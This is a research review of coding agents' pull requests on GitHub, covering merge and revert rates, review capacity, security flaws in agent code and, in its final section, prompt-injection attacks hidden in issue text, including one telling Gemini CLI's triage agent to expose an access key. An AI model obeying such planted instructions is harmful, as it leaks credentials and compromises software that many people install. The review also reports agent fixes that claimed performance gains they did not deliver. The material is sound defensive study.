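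Repairs are the type of change closest to resolving a bug report. Projects merged undisclosed agent repairs only 1.2 percentage points less often than human repairs, with an interval from 2.7 points less to 0.3 points more. This result is tentative because the language model that classified the changes was less reliable at recognising repairs. It suggests that an agent used by a developer is about as successful at getting repairs merged as the people who already work on the project.

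Disclosed agents may have lower merge rates because maintainers inspect openly automated work more strictly, or because developers supervise it less. Copilot's rates fit both explanations. Projects merged 86.6% of its work when a developer submitted it and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request itself. They merged 88% to 90% of Claude's work whether or not it was disclosed, so the label alone is unlikely to explain the lower rates. Claude Code acts through the developer's account, so a person is visibly responsible for the change either way. But these rates pool all projects, and the choice of project could again explain part of the difference.

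How long a pull request waits to be merged or closed depends on the project, more so when an agent wrote it than when a person did. Russo compared both kinds in 280 AIDev repositories and found that the variance in typical waits between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests.

Comparisons within repositories, however, can only use projects where both agents and people submit work. When Dautovi and Wu looked for human pull requests of similar date and size in the same repositories, they found none for 2,194 of 3,760 agent pull requests. Such comparisons therefore leave out projects where agents do almost all the work.

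### Repairs and reverts after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether merged code from the five AIDev agents later needed repairs, using repositories with at least 500 stars. For each merged pull request, they searched the following 30 days for a merged bug fix that changed one of the same files. Such a fix may be unrelated to the earlier change, so Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each one repaired something that change had introduced. A human annotator agreed with the model in 54 of 60 sampled cases where it had found such a repair.

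In the first half of 2025, verified repairs followed 74 of 2,012 merged pull requests from agents (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 from humans (2.34%), a difference of about 13 per thousand. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (interval 1.10 to 2.39). Later fixes of any kind to the same files followed 20.9% of agents' merged pull requests and 14.7% of humans', but most of those fixes repaired something else.

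When an agent's work needed repair, the same agent wrote the repair about 70% of the time, and a person wrote it 27% of the time. Nobody recorded who noticed the faults, and a developer may have had to point them out to the agent.

Kraishan measured a more drastic outcome, reverts within 90 days, for pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted | Odds compared with human |
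|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| Human | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 1 |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance would explain. Codex's result looks hard to reconcile with the repair study, in which 5.5% of Codex's merges needed a verified repair, the highest share of any agent.

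Both results can be right, because a developer can repair a change without reverting it. For example, a developer who finds a small mistake in a Codex change can ask Codex to correct it in a second pull request. The first change then counts as repaired but not reverted. An agent can therefore have many changes that need small repairs and few that are bad enough to revert.

The two studies also compare agents with people in different ways. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues calculated their odds within repositories. Kraishan's human pull requests all came from 810 repositories, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from those repositories. Most of the Codex changes must therefore come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. If those projects rarely revert anything, perhaps because one person runs them, Codex will have a low revert rate whatever the quality of its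 code.

Kraishan's method of counting reverts adds noise. Kraishan checked commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and identified reverts by their commit messages. This misses faulty changes that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. As described, the method could also count reverts of other people's changes to the same file, which would raise the rate for anyone who works on files that change often.

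The repair study is better evidence on whether agents' changes are as sound as human ones, because it checked what each fix repaired and controlled for the project. But its odds don't account for the size or difficulty of the changes, and the lower end of the interval is close to no difference.

Kraishan also searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for patterns that often indicate security holes. Patterns for at least one of eight classes of weakness appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Agents were less likely to write passwords or keys directly into the code (0.9% against 2.2%) or to use commands that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%). No class was reliably more common in agents' work. Claude Code was the exception, with a pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests, but these were several times larger than anyone else's.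 A matching pattern doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code, and many holes match no simple pattern, so security experiments are a better test.

In the infrastructure study, Barrak and colleagues looked for another kind of weakness, wasteful or fragile choices such as keeping a system's only record of its set-up on a local disk, and found no difference between agents and humans. They compared 2,645 pairs of pull requests, each with one by an agent and one by a human from the same repository and period. New weaknesses of this kind appeared in 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the human ones. Both agents and humans introduced most of them when creating new infrastructure.

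### Difficulty, hidden help and undiscovered faults

GitHub doesn't record how hard a task was, and developers decide which tasks to give an agent. Agents will look better than they are if developers give them the simple tasks, and may look worse if they get the tedious ones that nobody wants. The size of a pull request is a poor measure of its difficulty. In the infrastructure study, the median undisclosed agent pull request changed 302 lines and the median human one changed 71, but long configuration files can be easy to write.

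Most of the human help behind a pull request is also hidden from the public record. A developer may have written a detailed plan, corrected the code by hand or thrown away earlier attempts. Suppose an agent produces acceptable code half the time, and the developer lets it try up to three times on each task and submits only acceptable work. The developer will submit work for about 88% of tasks. If the project merges all of it, the agent's public merge rate will be 100%, even though half of its attempts fail.

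Counts of repairs or reverts don't include undiscovered faults. Qi and colleagues looked for such faults by running code before and after 30 merged performance fixes by agents. Eighteen fixes delivered the claimed improvement, three improved performance less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered, though not every such change is a fault. The researchers chose fixes that were practical to run and tested no human fixes for comparison, so the result doesn't show that agents leave more hidden faults than people do.

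Nearly all of these records are also from 2025. Only the infrastructure study runs into 2026, and it ends in May, before the current models were released. AIDev labels each pull request with the product, such as Codex or Cursor, but not the model, so researchers can't use the labels to follow progress from one model to the next.

### Sixteen random issues from one tracker

A small trial at the University of California, Berkeley, avoided two of these problems by choosing issues at random and reporting the human work involved. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *CHIA*, ran agents on the tracker of CIRCT, a compiler that translates descriptions of computer chips into standard formats. A simple filter excluded feature requests, issues without any code and issues for which someone had already proposed a change. The remaining work went through four steps:

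1. An agent judged whether the issue described a real bug with a single clear solution.
2. If so, an agent tried to reproduce the bug and wrote a script that triggers it.
3. Another agent tried to fix the bug.
4. Ordinary software, with no AI involved, ran the script and CIRCT's full set of tests.

| Outcome | Issues (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Not a bug | 5 |
| A bug, but no single clear solution | 4 |
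| Already fixed | 2 |
| Fixed by the agents | 5 |

The agents fixed every issue that was ready for a repair, but fewer than a third of the issues in the sample were ready. For the other 11, a new patch would have been useless or premature, and an agent that always writes one would have opened 11 pull requests that the maintainers would have had to reject. SWE-bench contains no such issues.

The researchers agreed with the agents' verdict on all 16 issues. They submitted three of the five fixes, and the maintainers merged all three after the agents made the changes requested. The researchers held back the other two because CIRCT lets only people fix issues marked as good for beginners. With only 16 issues, the true share ready for repair could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%. It may also be higher among new reports, since issues that nobody could resolve, or wanted to, stay open and accumulate.

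Judging whether an issue was ready was harder than the final results suggest. In an early version of the trial, one agent decided that issue 8508 had a clear solution, but a second agent fixed it with a different one. The researchers then required the first agent to list every good solution and stop if it found more than one, and after that it reliably left the issue alone.

The agents finished all 16 issues in under 45 minutes, and an issue that went through every stage cost about $4 in model fees. A graduate student who was new to CIRCT then spent about an hour reviewing each fix, which a merge record would not show, and another ten minutes writing the pull request by hand, as the project's rules on AI require.

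## Volume of agent code and the capacity to review it

Developers can run as many coding agents as they can pay for, but someone still has to decide what to merge. In September 2026, agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March. Automated testing has grown along with the code, but human review has not. In leading AI projects, people seem to write about as many review comments as they did in early 2024, spread over nearly three times as much code.

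### How much code agents submit

*Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on activity across its site, gives the broadest count. The latest edition covers the twelve months to 30 September 2026, and Under30CEO (2026) compares its totals with those of the two previous years.

| Activity on GitHub | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10.0 billion | 12.9 billion | 34.3 billion | 2.7 |
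| Pushes (uploads of commits) | 5.2 billion | 6.7 billion | 17.9 billion | 2.7 |
| Merged pull requests | 402 million | 538 million | 1.3 billion | 2.4 |

All three had grown by only about 30% the year before. Activity began to climb in January 2026 and rose steeply around June, according to *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), an account of the report by the Japanese technology site @IT. The surge coincided with better models, agents that can work for days, and wider use of agents on remote servers.

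Agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, gives about 4 million for September 2025 and over 17 million for March 2026. If these counts are comparable, the number grew about 27-fold in a year.

Even so, GitHub's figure for the share of pull requests started by agents is probably too low. Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026) points out that it covers only those that began with an agent's draft and that GitHub could detect. If 17 million pull requests were 17% of the total in March, the total was about 100 million, and 83 million had no detected agent. By the same calculation, September had up to 275 million, of which up to 165 million had no detected agent. The number with no detected agent therefore grew by up to a factor of two in six months.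 People are unlikely to have raised their output that fast, and GitHub leaves out the bots it can identify, so undetected agents probably started many of these pull requests.

GitHub sells a coding agent, Copilot, and benefits if people think everyone is adopting such tools, but it has also had to pay for the extra traffic. In 2026 it added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of fast storage, and on 17 August a new traffic peak contributed to an outage of nearly eight hours. GitHub admitted that it had expanded some capacity too late, though it did not blame agents directly.

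The commit figures call for more caution than the pull request figures. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported nearly 1 billion commits for 2025, while the new edition gives 12.9 billion for the same year, probably because it includes private repositories. The monthly figures are also too low for the annual total of 34.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) reports 1.4 billion commits in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. Even if every month up to April matched April's figure and every month from May to August matched August's, the year would total less than 29 billion. At least part of the September jump therefore probably reflects a change in what GitHub counted.

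About 55% of all commits since June went to new repositories rather than established projects. Many of these repositories may have no users yet and no maintainer apart from the person running the agent.

### Why other counts are lower

Independent trackers, which can see only public repositories, find a much smaller share of agent work. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) looks for the marks agents leave in public pull requests. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, searched for traces of AI in open-source AI projects, where one might expect heavy use.

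| Source and date | Share of pull requests | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, September 2026 | Over 40% | Pull requests that began with a detected agent draft |
| Amplifying, to 31 October 2026 | 21% | Sampled public pull requests with an agent's mark |
| Bodkin and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | 17% | Pull requests in AI projects with traceable AI use |
| GitHub's sample by industry | At most about 9% | Agent-opened pull requests in public repositories created from 2022 to 2026 |

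Private work probably explains much of the difference. Amplifying counted about 1.6 million Claude Code pull requests in its latest week, or 230,000 a day. Claude's mark appeared on about a fifth of public pull requests at the end of October, so public projects must receive a little over a million a day. GitHub's September figures imply up to nine million a day across the whole site. By this rough estimate, about an eighth of all pull requests are public, so GitHub's 40% figure mostly covers private work.

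Bodkin and colleagues' series ends in June, just as activity began to surge, and the sample by industry includes repositories from years when agents barely existed. The marks of agent work are also incomplete, since Barrak and colleagues found that most agent work on infrastructure code was undisclosed.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has published a much lower figure. Its AI Diffusion report shows agent-linked pull requests growing from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months, according to ETN's *Microsoftin data*. The same report counts only 380 million pushes in the first quarter of the year, a small fraction of what the *Octoverse* total implies, so it probably covers only public repositories.

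People still did most of the work this spring on the open-source projects that other software depends on most. AI World (2026) found that human-authored contributions to these projects rose from around 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months, probably with help from AI tools, then fell for two months in a row. If the decline continued at that pace, agents would write more of the pull requests than people within a year. AI World calls this seemingly unrealistic, and two months of decline are a weak basis for a forecast.

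### Work at the weekend

Amplifying's daily counts show how closely agent activity follows people's working hours. The figures below are averages for public pull requests from 11 May to 31 October 2026.

| Agent | Per weekday | Per weekend day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,687 | 2,096 | −22% |
| Devin | 1,357 | 1,190 | −12.3% |
| Cursor | 10,674 | 9,541 | −10.6% |
| Codex | 28,566 | 26,485 | −7.3% |
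| Jules | 5,043 | 4,936 | −2.1% |
| Claude Code | 93,703 | 94,576 | +0.9% |

Together the six agents open 2.3% fewer pull requests on a weekend day than on a weekday. This small drop is evidence against Amplifying's conclusion that coding agents are mostly a workday tool. Claude Code, which opens two thirds of the pull requests, has no weekend drop. For the other five agents together, the drop is 8.4%.

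The counts don't prove that agents are working while their operators rest. A hobbyist who spends Saturday using Claude Code produces the same record as an agent that someone left running on Friday evening. Copilot's larger weekend dip fits Amplifying's view that companies use it more, since office staff start fewer tasks then. Hourly records for single accounts would be better evidence, because few people open pull requests around the clock. Comparing the counts with human pull requests from the same weekends would also help.

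Reviewers feel the effect whichever explanation is right. If pull requests arrive at an even rate all week, maintainers who work five days a week have to handle 1.4 days' worth each working day to keep the queue from growing.

### What the extra code produced

More pull requests could mean more finished software or just more activity. He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that pull requests were at 2.09 times the baseline, while merge and revert rates were flat. The flat revert rate is an encouraging sign about the average change, because a collapse in quality would probably have raised it.

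A flat revert rate still means more reverts in total. A team that used to merge 100 changes a month and revert five would now merge 209 and revert about ten. The rate could also stay flat while the code got worse, if people looked at it less closely.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases, the versions a project publishes for its users, by only 30%. At the upper end, developers now put about 2.2 times as much recorded activity into each release (2.8 / 1.3).

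Part of that gap may come from agents that commit after every small step, which raises the count without producing more software. New repositories with a configuration file for agents had on average eight times as many commits as those without one, but people may add such files mainly to projects they already plan to work on heavily. Part of the gap may also be real work waiting for testing, review or a decision about whether anyone wants it. The totals can't show how much each cause contributes.

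Some of the additional volume is useful. Projects merged over 30 million pull requests in the year from Dependabot, a tool that automatically updates the outside components a project relies on, and they applied updates that remove known weaknesses at about twice the pace of 2025. These changes are narrow and repetitive, and tests can usually catch the ones that break something.

Automated testing has kept up with merges so far because GitHub can buy more processors when demand rises. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GitHub's automation service, which runs projects' tests among other jobs, ran 3.26 billion times in September, more than four times as often as a year earlier. Merges grew nearly fourfold over the same period, so each merged change gets about as much automated work as before.

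### How closely people review

Bodkin and colleagues measured what happened to human review over the same period. They examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, all AI developers or larger companies with notable AI projects, and compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods found no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters to June 2026. They used two measures:

- the review rate, which is the share of merged pull requests that someone other than the author formally reviewed;
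- the comment rate, which is the number of comments people left on particular lines, per thousand lines changed, in the pull requests that people reviewed.

The study classed the 42 accounts with 300 or more merged pull requests in any one quarter as "fleet operators", on the assumption that such accounts use automation.

| Pull requests | Human review rate by mid-2026 | Comment rate in mid-2026, as a share of early 2024 |
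|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | About 80%, as in early 2024 | 46% |
| AI detected | Typically about 8 points lower | 36% |
| Fleet operators | Under 30%, from about 50% in early 2024 | Much lower, from few comments |

Most ordinary changes still get a review, but reviewers write far fewer comments relative to the amount of code. The eight-point gap for AI work disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so it probably comes from a few prolific people whose AI-written changes often skip review. The drop for fleet operators is also smaller, to about 40%, among repositories that were active throughout.

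Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code volume grew by 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. With comments per line at 46% of the old rate, that contributor would receive 2.83 × 0.46 = 1.3 times as many comments. For contributors with detected AI use, the result is about 1.1 times. The calculation is only approximate because it mixes medians with pooled averages, but it suggests that reviewers are giving roughly the same total attention to much more code.

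A drop in comments per line doesn't necessarily mean that more faults get through. Linters and AI reviewers may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out. Agent-written changes may also contain more tests and routine code, which need less discussion. And a reviewer can read carefully without commenting. Still, comments on changes with no detected AI also fell by more than half. Some of those changes must contain undetected agent code, but reviewers with longer queues may also be spending less time on everyone's work.

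These are mostly organised projects with colleagues who can review the code. Elsewhere, there is often nobody else to review it. Raida and Hou found that 78.9% of agent pull requests are each handled by a single developer. This agrees with what Yoshioka and colleagues found in AIDev. A developer who checks the agent's work carefully before submitting it may not need a second reader.

In September, GitHub projects merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, against about 86% of the others, whereas in February the agents' merge rate had been lower. Better models may have contributed to this change, and so may a larger share of developers approving their own agents' work without a second reader.

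### What one reviewer can take in

Reviewing is slow because the reviewer has to understand the change. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty. They also cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues that linked participation in review to the number of defects found after release.

Older studies of code inspection found that reviewers quickly lose focus. The best-known analysis, described in Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), covers about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they read faster or took on more code at once. Cohen recommended reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, at fewer than 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. His company sold code review software, so it had an interest in the subject, and the defect counts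 exclude defects that everyone missed.

The median undisclosed agent pull request in Barrak and colleagues' infrastructure study changed 302 lines, which would take about an hour to review at 300 lines an hour. A reviewer who needs a break after 90 minutes could properly read one such pull request and half of another.

The Berkeley trial on the CIRCT compiler gives a similar figure from practice. The agents produced a fix about every nine minutes, and a graduate student spent about an hour reviewing each. If that pace continued day and night, the agents would produce about 1,120 fixes a week, enough to occupy 28 full-time reviewers. No tracker has that many bugs ready for repair, and a maintainer who knew the compiler would review faster than a newcomer. But the model fees came to only a few dollars an issue, so an hour of skilled review easily costs more.

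Smaller pull requests would be easier to review. At the end of July GitHub released a preview of "stacked" pull requests, which split a large change into a series that reviewers can approve one at a time, and more than 264,000 people had used the feature by September. Agents' pull requests could benefit from splitting because 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent. Splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, though, and reviewers may find it harder to notice a fault in how two parts fit together when the parts arrive separately.

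Review also depends on skills that people may practise less when agents write the code. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues describe, developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Because the experiments studied people learning something new, they are relevant to how future maintainers will develop these skills, but they don't establish that experienced maintainers lose skills they already have.

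### Maintainers and unwanted contributions

Open-source maintainers have less control over their workload than company teams do, because strangers can send them pull requests. GitHub has compared the flood of poor AI contributions to a denial-of-service attack on human attention. Such an attack disables a system by sending it more requests than it can handle. @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026), which summarises GitHub's February post, adds that maintainers would often finish sooner by redoing the work themselves than by fixing what they received. About 36 million developers joined GitHub in 2025, many of them beginners, and the number of people willing to maintain projects has not kept pace.

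Respondents to an October 2026 Linux Foundation survey judged about 25% of incoming pull requests to be low-quality AI work, and 31% in large projects. These figures are impressions from only 234 respondents. A reviewer can see that a change is bad but often has to guess whether an AI wrote it, and some people may now blame AI for any careless contribution.

The burden is substantial even if the true share is somewhat lower. If a project receives 200 pull requests a month, a quarter of them worthless, and a maintainer needs 15 minutes to recognise and decline each worthless one, this takes 12.5 hours a month, in addition to the time spent reviewing useful changes.

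This experience is compatible with GitHub's 90% merge rate, which covers all repositories, including private ones where developers approve their own agents' work. The survey reflects submissions to projects that others want to contribute to. Qi and colleagues found the same divide in performance fixes, where projects rejected nearly all those from accounts with no recognised connection to them.

GitHub now lets maintainers turn off pull requests for a repository. This stops the influx immediately, but it also blocks good fixes from unknown contributors. Projects can instead restrict only some kinds of work, as CIRCT does with its beginners' issues to protect the tasks that new contributors learn from. Maintainers have also begun using AI to sort issues, find duplicates and apply labels, which leaves them more time for decisions that need a person.

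The history of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that the problem can ease. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's cash rewards for security reports in early 2026 after a stream of worthless ones, many of them written with AI. These weren't pull requests, but they took up the same people's time. The reports later improved, though it is hard to tell how much of this came from ending the rewards, which gave people a reason to send in guesses, and how much from better models, which make fewer of them. Better reports don't necessarily mean less work, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly but has to investigate a plausible report.

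### AI reviewers

One response to the shortage of reviewers is to have AI review code too, but automated review may not be keeping pace either. Use of AI-assisted code review on GitHub grew by more than 90% over the year, while merged pull requests grew by about 140%. This comparison is uncertain because "use" may count customers rather than reviews.

The hardest changes to review are those that look right and pass their tests but don't work as described. The Codex fix to wavesurfer.js was one of these. Its description and general structure fitted its purpose, and a reviewer would have had to follow the data through the code to notice that it didn't work for decoded audio.

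A misleading description could fool an AI reviewer that reads only the changed lines, just as it could fool a hurried person. An AI reviewer that runs the code has an advantage because it can write a small experiment for every pull request without getting tired. Qi and colleagues exposed several faulty performance fixes by measuring the program before and after the change. This method works best when the claim is easy to measure, and it can't show whether maintainers want a feature.

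An imperfect AI reviewer can still save people a lot of time. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pull requests that pass their tests are wrong, and the reviewer flags 70 of those along with 90 of the 900 correct ones. People then have to review 160 changes instead of 1,000. If they merge the other 840 unread, 30 of those (3.6%) will be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those 30 changes do. They are also likely to be the most convincing of the wrong changes, so someone who later reads them quickly may miss the errors too.

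These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend heavily on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer. If one model writes the change and another copy reviews it, both may misread the issue in the same way, so a second or third copy adds little. Agents do sometimes disagree. In the CIRCT trial, a second agent's fix exposed the first one's misjudgment. Such disagreements are an easy way to spot changes that a person should look at. Agreement is weaker evidence, because it may come from a shared error.

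Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. That standard is sensible for code whose failure could do serious harm, but human review of ordinary code doesn't meet it either. In their study, people commented on specific lines in only 20% to 26% of pull requests outside the fleet accounts. A fairer test would give people, AI reviewers and the two together the same patches, containing faults known only to the testers, under working reviewers' usual time limits. It would count both the faults they miss and the sound changes they reject.

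### Checking a sample

Bodkin and colleagues propose using scarce human attention differently, in what they call a comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of completed work, which may consist of hundreds of pull requests, and questions the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Those people have to explain the design, the code's behavior and the reasons for their choices without an AI answering for them. If they can't, nothing that depends on the work may be released until they can. The proposal is aimed at AI companies, but the sampling would work for any team that merges more code than it can read.

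If a share p of the work would fail an audit, and the auditor picks n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. The number of audits needed depends on the share of bad work, so an organisation could discover a widespread loss of understanding with relatively few audits, however much code its agents write.

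Rare faults take many more audits to find. If one piece of work in a thousand contains a serious fault, an auditor needs about 4,600 audits for a 99% chance of picking at least one faulty piece, and would still have to recognise the fault. Random sampling also assumes that people can't predict or influence which work the auditor picks. The scheme hasn't been tried inside a company, so nobody knows how often teams would fail, or whether they would respond by learning their code better or by rehearsing their answers. Bodkin and colleagues try to limit rehearsal by giving short notice and letting auditors depart from their prepared questions.

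## Security of agent-written code and attacks through issues

A hurried reviewer or a sampled audit can easily miss a security hole, because the code works normally until someone attacks it. Coding agents can introduce these holes by making a mistake in the code they write, by following instructions that an outsider has planted in text they read, or by installing a harmful package. On tasks with a known security trap, the best agents of 2026 write working code about 90% of the time, but working code that also avoids the trap only about a quarter of the time. Attacks through issues still seem rare, but a single successful one can reach everyone who installs the software. Four of five current models resisted all the real attacks that researchers replayed.

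### Working code with a hole in it

For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from Python projects. A human developer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and the project had later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the flaw, and ran two sets of hidden tests, one for function and one for the vulnerability. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code on 57.0% of the tasks but passed both sets on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Naming the type of weakness to avoid raised the 11.8% only to 15.1%.

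One of the tasks shows how code can pass every functional test and still be unsafe. Django has an internal function that compares the password a visitor types with the one on record. When an account has no usable password, the secure version of the function does a dummy calculation before rejecting the attempt, so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version rejected it immediately. Both versions always return the right result, so both pass any test that checks only the result. But with the agent's version, an attacker can work out which usernames exist by timing the responses.

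Functional tests mostly check that ordinary inputs produce the expected results. A security vulnerability may appear only with an input that no ordinary user would send, or in something the tests don't measure, such as how long the code takes to run.

### Results with 2026 models

Newer models write far more working code, but most of it is still vulnerable. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports results on SusVibes for GPT-5.4. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) followed with a broader test, which turned 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into 450 tasks. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions never mention security, and the security tests attack the finished program.

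| Benchmark | Agent | Code works | Code works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SusVibes | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 28.5% | 31% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | About 90% | 25.1% | About 28% |

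Of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score and Kimi K3 had the worst, at 16.4%. Fable 5 avoided a given vulnerability in all three of the tasks involving it only about 12% of the time, so an agent that gets a security problem right once may well get it wrong in the next file.

Kimi K3's attempt at one Java task shows that thorough testing by an agent doesn't necessarily make its code secure. The agent had to rewrite a service that imports settings from uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a fault with damaged files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because its code read the files with a library's default loader, which lets a file's contents determine what kinds of objects the program creates. An attacker can exploit this with a malicious file. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol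 used the library's restricted loader and passed both sets of tests.

Remembering the original code can lower a model's score here, although it raised scores on SWE-bench. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts per model and found that Sol and Fable 5 often reproduced the project's old code, including its vulnerability.

The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, which a careful programmer checks for by habit. On these, 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure. They did worst where security depends on a decision about how people will use the program. 2.4% of attempts prevented the program from contacting addresses it shouldn't, and 0.7% prevented it from revealing information it shouldn't.

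Wu and colleagues conclude that agents don't anticipate how someone might attack the code. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but some tasks may also have a flaw that OpenAI found in SWE-bench, where tests enforced requirements missing from the instructions. For example, an engineer can't always guess which information a company considers private. A human score on the same tasks would help separate the two explanations, but the benchmark doesn't have one.

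Part of the problem is easy to fix. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its functional score fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained one. The added sentence gave Sol no new information about the flaw, so much of its failure must have come from not attending to security, although more than half of its solutions still failed with the sentence included.

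### Holes that spread through a project

Agents learn a project's conventions by reading its code, and they can pick up its mistakes the same way. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested five agents on 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. They used the same task with two versions of the project's code. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the safety check that the new code needed in one version but lacked it in the other.

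On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91.0% to 42.0%. The 91.0% is much higher than Sol's scores above because all these tasks concern memory errors, and a solution only had to compile and withstand one known attack. A warning against copying bugs reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to check their own insecure solutions for bugs, the agents identified the security flaw in 69.9% of cases. If Sol found flaws at that average rate and fixed every one it found, its share of insecure solutions would fall from 58% to about 17%. A separate security review by the same agent therefore seems worthwhile, though the test covered only insecure code and so doesn't show how often such a review would raise false alarms. Projects also have a new reason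 to fix existing vulnerabilities, because an agent may copy any that remain.

### Are people any better?

Benchmarks like these can't rank agents against people, because they include only tasks that people got wrong. SusVibes uses features that developers first wrote insecurely, so those developers all failed its security tests. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) is meant to make the comparison fairer. Its 105 tasks recreate the situations in which developers introduced memory errors. The best agent wrote correct and secure code in 23.8% of them, but the human score is again zero by design.

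Studies of real-world code disagree on whether agents introduce more security weaknesses than people. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers' sessions with coding agents, commits written mostly by an agent introduced weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits, as measured by an automatic scanner. In Kraishan's search of GitHub pull requests, agents as a group did no worse than people. The two studies cover different users and projects, and neither method proves that a weakness is exploitable. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that people introduced more vulnerabilities than AI in total, but that AI's share of new vulnerabilities was larger than its share of fixes.

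Controlled trials don't settle the question either. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes one trial in which AI assistance did not make novices' code less secure and another in which it made participants' code less secure. The evidence shows that agents leave many vulnerabilities when nobody mentions security, but it doesn't show that a typical engineer would leave fewer.

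### Why an issue is untrusted input

Many projects now have an agent sort new issues or start on a repair, and on most public projects anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue. A language model receives its instructions and the issue as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where an agent will read them, so that the agent follows them. The agent often holds credentials, such as a key that allows changes to the code, and can run commands, so even an attacker with no rights in the project can use the agent's rights by controlling it.

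GitHub lets authors put comments in an issue's raw text that the page doesn't display but an agent usually receives, so the maintainer may never see an attack placed there. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched for attacks in the hidden text of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. It found 43, or about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 24 were aimed at an agent that the project itself ran, and 19 were attempts to steal credentials. The true number is higher, because the search left out attacks in visible text.

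One of the 43 attacks appeared in July 2026 in the issue tracker of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. It looked like an ordinary bug report, but hidden text told the agent that looks for duplicate issues to expose the project's access key. Nakibly and Babo recorded what attackers posted, not whether the live agents obeyed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, and in November 34 of the 43 attacks, including this one, were still online where any agent could read them.

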